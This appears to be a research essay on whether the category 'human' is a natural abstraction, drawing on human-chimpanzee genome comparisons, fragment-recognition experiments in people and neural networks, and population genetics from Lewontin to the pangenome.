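Some of these differences also vary among people or among chimpanzees, and the fixed differences that separate the species account for 1.06% of bases or less. At 1.06%, the expected number in a piece falls to 1.6 and the chance of none rises to 20%. An observer learns almost nothing from a piece without a fixed difference, so a random piece leaves about 0.2 of the 1 bit unknown on average, against 0.08 bits for each trait in the toy test. The piece has to be about 430 bases long to bring the chance of no fixed difference down to 1%, and about 1,300 to bring it down to one in a million.

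This calculation assumes that the observer can tell where in the genome the piece came from, which is impossible for very short pieces. There are only about a million possible sequences of ten bases, so each would appear about 3,000 times in a random genome of three billion bases. A piece needs at least 16 bases before the possible sequences outnumber the positions in the genome, and real genomes contain so many repeats that a piece usually has to be longer.

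The 1.2% figure also covers only sequence that lines up between the two species. The 2005 comparison found that, because of insertions and deletions, about 1.5% of the main, less repetitive part of each genome had no counterpart in the other. Counting these differences along with the single-base ones lowers the identity to roughly the 96% announced in the US National Human Genome Research Institute's press release *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005). But the genome sequences available then were missing many of the most repetitive regions.

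Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled in nearly all of those regions for six species of ape, including the chimpanzee. They compared the complete genomes and found that 12.5 to 27.3% of an ape genome either did not align or had no simple one-to-one match, with the highest figure coming from comparisons with gorillas. These gaps covered 5 to 15 times as much sequence as the single-base differences.

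Putting 12.5% into the formula in place of 1.2% would be a mistake. A single insertion can be thousands of bases long, so a 150-base piece usually falls either entirely inside a gap or entirely outside. A piece inside a gap may be a sequence that chimpanzees don't have anywhere, which would settle the question. But it may also be an extra copy of something both species have. *SRGAP2C*, for example, a gene found only in humans, is a partial copy of a gene that chimpanzees also have, so a short piece of it can look much like the chimpanzee original. Repeats of various kinds make up more than half of the apes' non-sex chromosomes.

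We can still put rough limits on the correction. Suppose that 12.5% of pieces fall in gaps and the rest follow the simple calculation. The share of uninformative pieces then falls from 16% to about 14% if every piece in a gap reveals the species, and rises to about 27% if none does. The true share is probably between these, because a gap is not always a difference between species. Yoo and colleagues attribute some of the gaps to the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. Even the two copies of the genome in a single gorilla, one from each parent, failed to align over nearly 14% of their length.

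Differences are also spread unevenly, which makes the average rate misleading. In an invented example, half the genome differs at 0.6% of positions and the other half at 1.8%. The average is still 1.2%, but the chance that a random 150-base piece has no difference rises from 16% to about 24%, because the half with the lower rate gains more of these pieces than the other half loses.

Real genomes contain much greater extremes. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,596 regions that changed unusually fast after the human and chimpanzee lines split, with at least 29 changes per 500 bases on the human side alone. At that rate, a 150-base piece has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of showing no change. At the other extreme are ultraconserved elements, stretches of at least 200 bases that are identical in humans, mice and rats, so a 150-base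 piece from one of them can't be used to distinguish a person from a mouse.

The fast regions cover only about 0.05% of the genome, so a random piece rarely comes from one. An earlier search found 3,268 such regions, but it compared the reconstructed common ancestor with a single human genome, so it counted some variation among people as a difference between species. Luo and colleagues used eight human genome copies to remove much of that variation. None of the eight came from an African population, so some of the remaining changes may not be shared by all humans.

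### Molecules and atoms

A single long DNA molecule is enough for an observer to identify a human, but a single haemoglobin molecule is not, though some other proteins differ between the species. With the sugar Neu5Gc, the evidence for "human" is its absence, which the observer can't establish from any single molecule on the cell. A water molecule or a carbon atom provides no evidence either way.

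A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raised this as a problem for the whole theory, using dogs as the example. Even if we label every atom and record its exact state, the state of one atom is consistent with a dog, a cat or an elephant, but the states of all the atoms together establish that the animal is a dog. "This is a dog" is therefore synergistic over the atoms, not redundant. The reader conceded that one atom does carry a little information, since an atom of flesh far from the centre is slightly better evidence for an elephant.

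The reader's other example was a precisely engineered nanomachine. The position of one of its arms might be consistent with both gathering resources and travelling fast, so even fairly large pieces do not show what the machine is doing. Membership in the category "human" largely avoids this difficulty at larger scales because cells copy the genome. The difficulty remains for many other facts about a person, such as whether they are sitting or standing, since a bent elbow is consistent with both.

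One way to avoid this problem is to use moments instead of atoms as the observables. Every frame of a three-dimensional film of a dog shows a dog, so that information is redundant over time. The reader thought this gave up too much, because many concepts are about how parts work together at one moment.

### Recognition from random parts

Wentworth agreed in his reply that strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts, since nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom. But he thought the weak form requires too little, because we could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He suggested an intermediate condition, that most random subsets containing 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise it. He hoped this would also imply an approximate form of mediation, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does.

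He also explained why the simple version fails. Just as two coins reveal whether they match only when we see both, 20 coins can hide one bit in whether the number of heads is even, and any 19 of them reveal nothing about it. This is called an XOR ("exclusive or") construction. If every possible group of 20 among 1,000 parts has its own set of coins, and every set hides the same bit, then any 20 parts (2%) reveal the bit, but any 19 reveal nothing about it.

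Wentworth noted that the parts have to be enormous, because each of the 1,000 parts belongs to about 7 × 10^39 groups of 20 and needs a coin for every group. He suggested that a reasonable limit on the size of the parts might therefore rescue the condition.

I doubt that a loose limit would be enough, because cryptographers have a much more compact way to do the same thing. Shamir's secret sharing, a method for splitting a secret among many holders, hides it in a curve, which in the simplest case is a straight line. The secret is the line's height at position 0, and 100 parts record its heights at positions 1 to 100. Any two parts determine the line and so reveal the secret, but one part alone reveals nothing if the heights run from 0 to 100 and wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each part needs only log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. With a more complicated curve, the version with 1,000 parts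 and groups of 20 needs about 10 bits per part.

The straight line also shows how mediation can fail. Any two parts are independent before we know the secret. Once we know it, a single part determines the line, and so all the other parts. Knowing the secret raises the information shared between any two parts from zero to 6.7 bits. Mediation can therefore fail completely even when every random 2% of the parts is enough for recognition.

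Nothing about DNA suggests that membership is hidden in this way. By the simple calculation, cutting a 150-base piece in half raises the chance of finding no difference from 16% to about 40%. The information is lost gradually as the piece gets shorter, whereas in secret sharing all of it is lost below the threshold. The secret-sharing example is therefore more of a problem for a general theorem than for "human".

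### A hierarchy of levels

The reader who raised the objection proposed building up in levels, with molecules as abstractions over atoms and larger things as abstractions over molecules, so that nobody would have to test "dog" directly against atoms. The reader admitted that this did not quite work either.

Thane Ruthenis gave a fuller version in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (September 2025). In his account, a dog's DNA, skull shape and bark are each synergistic over smaller pieces, because the pieces have to be in the right arrangement. But each of these features is enough to identify the dog, so "dog" is redundant over the features. The same reasoning applies to "human". We learn nothing about species from a single atom of DNA, but we can usually identify the species from several hundred bases in order, and nearly every block of tissue contains such a sequence many times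 over.

Ruthenis also found that the amount of material needed depends heavily on where it comes from. By my estimate, a piece of DNA 430 base pairs long has fewer than 30,000 atoms. That many atoms of water from the same cell would be useless. This is a reason to doubt that any fixed percentage of atoms is the right condition.

The features are redundant only if we already know what sort of object we have. A dog's head may belong to a statue, so it identifies a dog only if we know that the object is an ordinary animal. Without that knowledge, Ruthenis argues, "dog" is synergistic, because establishing it takes nearly the whole list of features. The tests above relied on a similar assumption, that the part came from an ordinary human or chimpanzee body. Without that assumption, 430 bases of human DNA show only that the DNA is human, since it might have come from a bag of donated blood or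 a dish of cultured cells.

The proposal is not yet a usable method. It requires computing the synergistic information in every subset of the parts, and 1,000 parts have about 10^301 subsets. It also counts some information twice. Two coins have 2 bits of entropy, but a description that gives each coin's result and whether they match takes 3 bits. Ruthenis hoped for a conceptual solution to the double counting but did not have one.

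One commenter suggested ignoring synergy and accepting an approximate result, as the theory of condensation does. Ruthenis replied that synergy was too large a feature of the world to ignore. Another commenter proposed applying redundancy directly to collections of subsets. "Dog" would then be redundant over all the sets of atoms that are enough to identify a dog, and the sets could overlap. Ruthenis thought a definition like this seemed more correct than the original.

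It is simpler, but it needs an independent rule for choosing the subsets. If we can pick only the pieces that reveal the answer, almost anything about a body becomes redundant, including whether it has a tattoo. Cubic millimetres of tissue are fairer because they are chosen without regard to species. Nearly any of them is enough to tell whether the body is human, but not whether it has a tattoo.

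Fixed blocks also have a limitation, because the contents of a body move. Ruthenis addresses this kind of problem in a sequel, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, and begins by conceding that the tools from the first part are insufficient. The example is a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which squares switch on and off by fixed rules. The pattern persists while the squares that compose it change. In the same way, a cubic millimetre at a fixed place in an artery holds different blood from one second to the next. This doesn't affect membership in the body, because the new blood carries the same genome. But a concept such as "this red cell" would need observables that move with the cell.

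## A person seen in fragments

An observer across the street has no tissue to sequence and must rely on light. The observables here are pieces of what reaches the eye, such as a patch of an image, a moving point or a fraction of a second of viewing. The latent variable is still membership in the category "human", but vision researchers have rarely asked people to tell humans from chimpanzees. They usually ask people to name an object or an action, so most of their results bear on membership only indirectly.

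Recognition also measures something narrower than redundancy, because a fragment may contain information that human eyes and brains cannot use. People's mistakes therefore put only an upper limit on the redundancy error.

### Moving dots

In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson reduced a moving body to 10 to 12 bright spots at the main joints. Viewers had a compelling impression of someone walking, running or dancing, without seeing skin, clothes or an outline. In a later experiment he showed ten dots for between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. At 0.2 seconds every viewer saw a moving person, and at 0.1 seconds 40% did.

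Some of the information is in the movement of each dot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Up, Down, Right, Left* describes an experiment in which people watched an 11-dot walker for two seconds and judged which way it was facing. They almost never failed, even with 100 extra dots scattered over the walker. They also succeeded when the experimenters scrambled the positions of the 11 dots, which destroys the shape of the body but preserves each dot's movement. Most of the useful movement came from the feet, and viewers could no longer use it when the display was upside down. But the task did not require viewers to see a person rather than, say, a cat, whose feet also swing forward.

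Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, tested people on videos in which any single frame looks like random speckle. These differ from a film of a dog, for which moments looked like a good choice of observables because every frame shows the dog. To make the videos, they took clips of five exercises, such as push-ups and jumping jacks, and transferred only the motion to a field of noise or scattered dots. After practising on 20 ordinary clips, 22 people named the exercise correctly in 99% of new ordinary clips, 84% of the noise clips and 79% of the dot clips. Guessing would give 20%. Specifying one of five equally likely exercises takes about 2.3 bits, and reaching 84% accuracy requires at least 1.3 bits. Nearly all of that information must be in the relation between frames, so it is synergistic over single frames.

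Larger observables help here too. If any fifth of a second of a walk is as informative as the clips Johansson showed, a ten-second walk contains fifty blocks, each enough for a viewer to see a person.

These experiments do not show that dots separate humans from other animals. A chimpanzee walking on its knuckles would produce a different arrangement of dots, but one walking upright would be harder to distinguish from a human, and none of these tasks included that comparison.

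### Where a fragment stops being recognisable

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They showed pieces of images from ten object categories to about 14,000 people online, who named what they saw. When most viewers recognised a piece, the researchers cropped it slightly or lowered its resolution and tested it again. They stopped when any further reduction made the piece unrecognisable to most people. These minimal pieces averaged about 15 pixels across.

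The share of viewers who named the object dropped by an average of 71 percentage points between the minimal piece and a trimmed version of it. For the computer vision models of the time, the drop was only 14 points, and they did worse than people on the minimal pieces.

A picture of a whole object usually contains several minimal pieces. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) notes that this makes recognition robust when something blocks part of the view. If a lamp post hides someone's face, a hand or a shoulder may be enough to recognise a person. But minimal pieces take longer to recognise. People who could look at one for as long as they liked did about as well as people who saw the whole object for a twentieth of a second.

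The object's identity is therefore redundant over pieces larger than the minimal ones and synergistic over smaller ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture is equally likely to show a person or something else. A guess from a minimal piece is wrong 5% of the time, and a guess from either half of it is wrong 40% of the time. The whole piece then provides 0.71 bits about which it is, and each half provides about 0.03 bits, so the whole provides about twelve times as much as the two separate halves added together.

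The sudden fall in recognition looks more like secret sharing than like the gradual loss in DNA. But part of the steepness comes from the method, because the search stops just before recognition fails, and Ullman and colleagues then compared each minimal piece with its least recognizable trimmed version.

Accuracy fell more gradually with a different method. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into small fragments. They showed 50 people between 12% and 100% of the fragments for a fifth of a second and had them choose among 12 possible answers. By their fitted curve, accuracy was about 83% with all the fragments, 52% with 35% of them and 21% with 12%. It fell by about 20 percentage points each time the number of fragments was halved.

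Both results can be right, because each picture may have its own sudden drop, and if the drops come at different sizes, the average over many pictures declines smoothly. In that case, no single fragment size would separate the redundant range from the synergistic one. The viewers needed far more than the 2% of parts that Wentworth suggested would be enough to recognise a dog from its atoms, but they had very little time, and an outline is already only a small part of a picture.

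### The pieces that networks use

The difference between 71 and 14 points may not show that people and machines recognise objects by different features, because people had selected the pieces. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes the same kind of search with a neural network in place of the viewers. The network's recognition fell by 99 points on minimal pieces it had selected itself from the pictures Ullman and colleagues used. In an earlier search by another group, a machine had also selected the pieces, and people's recognition fell only slightly because they did badly on those pieces to begin with.

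| Who selected the pieces | Fall in recognition among people | Fall in recognition for networks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71 points | 14 points |
| A network | Small | 99 points in one study, moderately large in another |

The fall for people measures a change in the share of viewers who succeed, while the fall for the network measures a change in the probability that one network assigns to the right answer, which went from 0.9999 to 0.0002 for a picture of glasses. A network that is nearly always certain will show a fall of almost 100 points wherever its answer changes, so the 99-point fall does not prove that it depends on precise details in the way people do.

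The more useful result is that networks recognise some pieces that people do not. Those pieces contain enough information to identify the object, so objects must be more redundant over fragments than human performance alone suggests. The same is probably true of people in pictures.

People and networks rely on different pieces, at least in the cases researchers have studied. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, cropped 36 first-person kitchen videos and tested more than 3,000 people and one video model. People's recognition fell sharply once a crop lost a decisive detail, such as a hand touching an object. The model's recognition declined gradually and relied on the surroundings, and its confidence was sometimes higher for a smaller crop. Human viewers again defined the minimal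 crops, so the earlier objection applies to comparing how steeply recognition fell. The researchers also chose half of the videos from those that another network had failed to classify. The finding about surroundings is less vulnerable to either problem.

*Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Networks trained to classify human actions did almost as well when the researchers erased the person and left the background, but no better than chance when they kept only the person. A swimming pool is good evidence of swimming even if no swimmer is visible. A network could similarly learn to detect people from chairs and pavements.

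This does not contradict the theorem about natural latents, because nothing required those networks to have a mediator. A classifier only has to predict the picture's label, and it can ignore the body if the background is enough for that. The theorem applies to a mind whose latent variable accounts for everything the body and the background have in common. A network that learns to predict one part of a scene from another comes closer to that condition, so it would be a better test.

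A network can also treat two images as the same when people do not. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes images generated to produce the same response as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of a network, so the network processes the two alike from that stage on. Researchers made such images for ten networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People often could not recognise the images at all, so the networks' categories include pictures that people would not put there.

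This counts heavily against a shared variable if "human" has to mean the same thing on every possible image, but the theorem guarantees much less than that. It covers only the observables to which both minds assign the same probabilities, and a synthetic image of this kind will almost never appear on a street. Two observers could agree about everyone they ever meet and still disagree completely about images designed to exploit one of them. Their agreement would do little to reassure anyone who wants an AI to protect people, because a capable AI could create situations that neither observer had met before.

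### What newer models recognise

Many of these differences come from studies of older networks. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, from 2018, found that the networks of that time could use short stretches of an edge but did not represent how the parts of an object fit together. Seven years later, in the experiment with broken outlines, most of the 1,038 models that Lonnqvist and colleagues tested still did badly, but GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without any special training. Training set size correlated strongly with success (0.81), while network design mattered relatively little.

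In that experiment, both people and models also did better when each fragment was a short line that followed the direction of the outline than when it was a dot with no direction. The difference was larger for models with more training data, which suggests that learners can acquire the human way of joining fragments by seeing enough images. The images showed objects such as pans, not people.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that all the models it covered recognised objects well in a standard set of everyday photographs. On a second set, mistakes decreased from earlier models to later ones. In one example, an older model recognised the people in a scene but left them out of its description. A model can therefore have information about a person that its answer omits, which is a reason to examine its internal variables as well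 as its output.

Moving dots were much harder for the models of 2025. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on dot displays of 228 actions with three possible answers each. On displays of a single person, the models' average scores ranged from about 34% to 41%. Guessing would give 33%, and two human raters scored about 93%. But the models received only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels, and a slow action may barely change in eight frames. They also had to identify the action, so a model could have recognized a person and still answered incorrectly.

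*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) addresses more directly whether a model sees a body at all. One version of Gemini mistook a still dot figure for a constellation, while later versions were much better at recognising a body in it. Rotating the figure by 20 degrees disrupted all the models tested in October 2025. None of these models is current, and scores on other hard tests have risen a lot since, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

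Training data and network design both seem to matter for processing motion. Standard video networks did much worse when Kumar and Giese removed everything but the motion. A network with a separate pathway for movement, which filtered out dots that did not move with their neighbours, did far better without training on motion-only videos, though it still did not match people. In this case, the display contained the information needed to recover the variable, but the networks that failed needed a different way of processing it.

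### Captions and photographs

If a model does have a variable that matches "person", it may have found that variable in the world or picked it up from people. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues had language models choose the odd one out from sets of three objects 4.7 million times. They derived 66 dimensions from the answers and could interpret them in human terms. The dimensions also matched activity in human brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. But the models had learned from text written by people who already sorted the world into bodies, tools and animals.

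Captions give a learner the concept directly. A network that has to predict captions as well as pictures will do better with a variable for whatever the word "person" refers to, even if that variable doesn't help it predict anything else in the picture. *Language modulates vision* (2025) compares three networks with the same design but different training. One learned from captions, one from human-assigned category labels, and one from images alone. After the researchers removed what the three had in common, the networks differed in which objects they represented as most alike. The source of supervision therefore affects a network's concepts.

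The theorem assumes that both minds have the same observables, so giving a network the views that people have meets one of its conditions. But photographs are a biased sample of those views. People take them at eye level, in visible light, usually with the subject in the middle, and very often the subject is a person. A network could learn "person" from them mainly because photographers care about people.

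Adding more kinds of data helps less than one might expect. Defenders of convergence reply that narrow collections produce narrow concepts, and that a learner with satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as photographs would settle on the concepts that fit all of them. Sceptics answer that people also designed those instruments and chose where to point them. This is a good objection to the claim that every possible mind would have the category "human", but a weaker one to the claim that minds which operate on streets and in buildings would have it. The latter claim covers most of the machines that people worry about.

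A second reply is that the human influence on the data partly reflects a fact about the world. Doors, chairs and stairs are sized for the people who use them. When influential agents organise their surroundings around a category, the category helps predict things far from any of its members. An observer who knew nothing about human language would still have reason to track whatever opens the doors. But that observer might group people with robots that open doors, so this reply supports a category of "door users" as much as it supports "human".

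Some evidence comes from animals and networks that learned without captions. Kumar and Giese cite recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, in which activity generalised from ordinary videos to versions that preserved only the motion, while current video networks had trouble doing so. Macaques share much of their visual system with people, so this is evidence about primates more than about minds in general. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network on ten million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and some of its units came to respond to human faces, human bodies and cat faces. But people had chosen what to film, and they often film faces and cats.

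A better experiment would remove human selection of the data as well as human descriptions of it. Researchers could place cameras, heat sensors, radar and floor sensors at random points in several environments and leave them running. Separate networks, each with a different combination of sensors and no earlier training on human data, would learn to predict missing or future readings.

The researchers would need labels afterwards to find out what the networks had learned, but they could limit how much information those labels add. If a network already has a variable for "human", a few labelled examples should be enough to locate it, just as a few examples are enough to learn the word "dog". As a control, they could try to locate arbitrary groupings, such as "people on Tuesdays and dogs on Fridays", with the same number of examples. They could then test the variable for redundancy and mediation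 across the fragments and sensors. It would probably fail mediation, because an arm and a leg in the same picture also share clothing, age and lighting.

The hardest part is including enough things that are nearly human. If almost every upright, warm, moving thing on a street is a person, then "human" and "upright, warm, moving thing" are the same variable there, and no amount of prediction can separate them. Mannequins would separate shape from warmth, and people in wheelchairs would separate "human" from "upright". To separate humans from their closest relatives, the sensors would also have to record other apes, far more often than the one in a thousand in the hospital example.

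## Living people beside other apes

Geneticists have sequenced the DNA of both people and other apes, so they can compare the two. The observables here are groups of living people, and the latent variable is the species profile, meaning the general statistics of humans as a group. If people are like the dogs Wentworth and Lorell describe, two large random groups should give nearly the same profile, while one person's DNA should not be enough to give it.

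One person is a poor guide to how common a genetic variant is in the species, because each person has only two copies of most of the genome. Suppose 30% of the species' copies of some stretch of DNA carry a certain variant, meaning an alternative version of that stretch. An estimate from one person can only be 0, 50 or 100%. An estimate from a random group of 1,000 people is typically within about 1 percentage point of the true figure, and one from 10,000 people is within about 0.3.

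Most of the genetic variants in any one person are common enough for such groups to measure. *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) analysed the genomes of about 880,000 British and American adults. A typical genome has 4.3 to 5.3 million small variants compared with the standard reference. In the median person, 98.4% of these have a frequency above 1% in the person's ancestry group. The remaining variants, roughly 70,000 to 85,000, are rare, and about 63 of them are new mutations not inherited from either parent.

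The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, which assembles many complete genomes into a shared reference, has come close to running the two-group test. The 88 genome copies in its first release included 91.92% of the 7.3 million common small variants in All of Us, a US health study with about 440,000 sequenced participants. Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) report in *HPRC2* that the second release, with 460 copies from 230 people, includes 99.43%. The consortium chose these people to cover as much common variation as possible, but even a randomly chosen group of that size would include a variant with a frequency of 1% about 99% of the time (1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 0.99).

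A group must be larger to reliably include rarer variants. When Lucas and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.1%, the second release covered only 83% of the variants. A random sample of 1,000 people would miss a variant with a frequency of 0.1% about 14% of the time, while a sample of 10,000 would almost never miss it. So the size of the groups limits how detailed a profile they can share.

The profile also has to consist of frequencies, because the list of things every human has keeps shrinking. One unusual person can remove a block of the genome from that list but hardly changes the block's frequency. Blocks shared by every genome made up about 85% of the reference genome in the first release, but only a little over 70% in the second.

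### Relatives, ancestry and culture

Mediation requires that, once we know the profile, learning about one group gives us no further information about another. Relatives are the simplest exception. If someone carries a variant with a frequency of 1%, a stranger has about a 2% chance of carrying it too, but a brother or sister has about a 50% chance. In simulations, *Familial Identification* measured how well DNA profiles separate siblings from unrelated pairs. The separation was weakest for a Navajo sample and strongest for an African American one, so the strength of DNA evidence that two people are siblings depends on their population.

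If the two groups were halves of one village, many people in one would have siblings in the other. Random sampling from the whole species nearly removes this problem. If everyone has three siblings, the chance that someone in one random group of 1,000 has a sibling in another is about 1,000 × 1,000 × 3 / 8 billion, or 1 in 2,700.

Ancestry can cause a much larger error. Suppose the species consists of two equally large populations, in which a variant has frequencies of 30% and 50%. We flip a coin to choose one population and draw two groups of 1,000 people from it. Even if we know that the species-wide frequency is 40%, we can still tell from the first group which population the second came from. This single variant therefore produces a mediation error of almost 1 bit. If each group instead mixes people from both populations at random, both groups have frequencies near 40% and share no further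 information.

Sex and age work the same way. Two random groups have about the same proportions of women and children, and those proportions are part of the species profile. But the children in two classes from the same school year are about the same age, and the patients in two maternity wards are the same sex. For groups like these, the latent variable has to include the shared age or sex as well as the species profile.

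Culture adds to the profile an alien would find by sampling people. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a country's laws are redundant over its citizens, police and courts, because these people mostly agree on what the laws are. Any natural latent over groups of them must therefore include the laws. Laws seem to be a poor candidate for a natural abstraction because people could change them, but an alien could do so only by changing what people do, not by thinking about the same people differently. By the same reasoning, an alien that samples only in France would find a profile in which nearly everyone speaks French, while one that samples worldwide would find the share of all people who speak it.

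Real observers rarely sample worldwide. In UK Biobank, one of the two collections Wright and colleagues used, 91.5% of participants belong to the European ancestry group. A national sample can also add many variants that a small worldwide one lacks. According to *An Icelandic pangenome reference*, a combined reference with 698 genome copies from Icelanders and 94 from diverse populations has about twice as many small variants as the worldwide reference alone. Two groups of Icelanders probably share many variants that would be very rare in a worldwide profile.

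An observer who can't choose the groups can still treat ancestry, language or age as background information. Wentworth and Lorell accept latent variables that are natural only given other information, but the result then depends on what we take as known. The species profile passes the test when the groups are drawn at random from the whole species, but it passes for local groups only if we add background information of this kind.

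### Divisions within the species

If the latent variable has to include ancestry for some groups, the divisions within the species may be as natural as the species. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin estimated how much of human diversity lies between groups, using data on 17 blood groups and enzymes from populations that he sorted into seven "races". *Diversity and its causes* reports that, on average, 85.4% of the diversity lay within populations, 8.3% between populations he had placed in the same race, and 6.3% between races.

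Lewontin measured diversity by entropy, so his figures translate directly into the terms used here. Learning someone's race removes about 6% of the uncertainty about which version one of their copies of a gene is, and learning their exact population removes about 15%. *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* praises his openness about how his choice of markers and populations might affect the result, but notes that his racial labels now look very dated.

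Lewontin concluded that racial classification was "of virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance". *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* explains that many readers mistakenly thought he was denying that genes could be used to assign people to populations, when he meant that the differences were too small for race to be a useful label. The best-known criticism came from the statistician A. W. F. Edwards in 2003, though Richard Spielman and Peter Smouse had anticipated it in 1976.

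Edwards's calculation shows how weak evidence from single genes adds up. If a variant has a frequency of 30% in one population and 70% in another, about 84% of the variance lies within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure. A guess at a person's population from one copy of this gene is wrong 30% of the time. With many independent genes that have the same pair of frequencies, one can guess the population whose typical versions are in the majority. This guess is wrong 2.6% of the time with 21 genes and about once in 77,000 cases with 101, although 84% of the variance at each gene still lies within the populations.

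In this model, population is an approximate natural latent over blocks of 101 genes, because we can infer it from any one block and the genes are independent once we know it. So passing the test doesn't show that a category is a species rather than a division within one.

Genes can identify a person's population even when the members of that population differ greatly from one another. David Witherspoon and colleagues (2007) asked how often two people from different populations are genetically more similar than two people from the same one. With 100 variable sites, this happened fairly often, even though those sites were enough to classify people accurately. Classification can work because it compares each person with population averages, which remove most individual variation. *On the Apportionment of Population Structure* reports that with many thousands of sites this overlap disappeared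 for populations that Witherspoon and colleagues described as geographically separated. But its own analysis found some overlap between Mayans and Surui and none between Adygei and Uygurs, even though the average difference between Adygei and Uygurs was only a quarter as large by a standard measure.

The blood markers that separated groups poorly were still useful for telling individuals apart. *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin* points out that forensic scientists in 1972 used the same markers to link samples to particular people.

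### Why the gap to other apes is sharper

The difference between species and populations is partly one of quantity. By the earlier estimate, a piece of DNA 430 bases long has a 99% chance of containing a fixed difference between humans and chimpanzees. The human genome has about 7.3 million common small variants in 3.1 billion bases, so the same piece contains on average about one site at which people commonly differ. It gives about 0.99 bits about whether its owner is a human or a chimpanzee, but only about 0.06 bits about race at Lewontin's average rate. Edwards's 101 genes would need at least 43,000 bases, and in practice far more, because neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together.

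The gap is just as clear between pairs of individuals. In 10,000 aligned bases, two people differ at about 10 positions, and a person and a chimpanzee at about 120. *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced* reports that 29% of directly matching proteins are identical in the two species' reference sets, and that some of the remaining differences also vary among people. An observer with a single protein may therefore learn nothing about which species it came from. But even if half of all proteins were uninformative, the chance that ten random proteins would all be uninformative would be only about 1 in 1,000.

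Humans also differ from chimpanzees in a way that human populations don't differ from each other. Humans and chimpanzees do not exchange genes, so a mutation that spreads through one species never reaches the other. People from all human populations have children together, and most common variants occur in many populations at different frequencies. Lucas and colleagues place each stretch of a person's chromosomes on a continuous map of genetic similarity. One Puerto Rican participant's chromosomes alternate between several regions of the map, and a Spanish participant has a few stretches closer to African samples. The researchers can divide the map into four classes when an analysis needs them, but they describe the classes as similarity to reference samples, not as identity.

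A graded position that can change along a chromosome therefore best explains genetic differences among humans. No living person's genome alternates between human and chimpanzee stretches. But the sharp division between humans and chimpanzees depends on the extinction of the intermediate populations, so it is a fact about the apes alive now.

### Kinship and other ways of sorting animals

Redundancy over DNA matters more if DNA shapes an animal's other features. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Zack Davis argues that DNA is the common cause of most of them. In his example, a blowhole is evidence that an animal is a dolphin, and so that it has flippers. But once we know that the animal has dolphin DNA, the blowhole is no further evidence that it has flippers. This is mediation, which Davis says requires that no other causal path connect the two features.

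A category based on habitat mediates much less of the correlation between features. "Finned animals that swim" includes both dolphins and trout, which share a body shape suited to water, but dolphins breathe air, are warm-blooded and nurse their young. Many features therefore remain correlated within the category, and whether a swimmer has gills or a blowhole still predicts many of its other traits. In Davis's view, related animals resemble one another in more respects than animals that live in the same place, so kinship supports more inferences.

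The category "human" also supports inferences about features nobody has checked. We can say that the adult human skeleton has 206 bones, though doctors have never counted most people's. Davis's explanation is that a complex organ evolves in steps, and each step has to become nearly universal before natural selection can build the next one on it. The basic design is therefore the same in almost every member of the species, while minor details vary from person to person.

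The argument has two limits when applied to people. The mediator in Davis's diagram is the DNA, and "human" is only a short summary of it that leaves out the roughly three million places where two people differ. Many causes other than DNA also link people's traits. Poor nutrition in childhood can affect both height and tooth enamel, so the two can remain correlated even among people with the same genes. Language, wealth and schooling connect many more traits. Davis's condition probably holds better for the anatomy of dolphins than for the behaviour of people.

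Davis was answering Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In a half-joking Twitter thread, Soares had claimed that it takes "staggering" mental gymnastics to believe that dolphins aren't fish. He argued that "fish" includes people and frogs if it means all the descendants of the first fish, and includes dolphins if it means creatures that swim. Only an awkward definition, he thought, includes lampreys and lungfish but leaves out dolphins.

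Under *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Davis's first response, Soares largely conceded the argument but maintained that adaptations to life in water form a real cluster, which people once had a word for. He also saw a weakness in any scheme based only on descent, because evolution has produced crab-like animals several times from different ancestors. He rejected the idea that ancestry is the one true way to organise living things.

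Davis does not defend that idea either. He accepts "tree" and "sea creature" as useful words for similarities that evolved separately, and he argues that a kinship category can leave out a branch that has changed a lot, as "monkey" leaves out apes and "reptile" leaves out birds. The remaining dispute is mostly about which questions matter. Someone watching a nature documentary may only need to know which animals swim, while a vet needs to know which ones breathe air.

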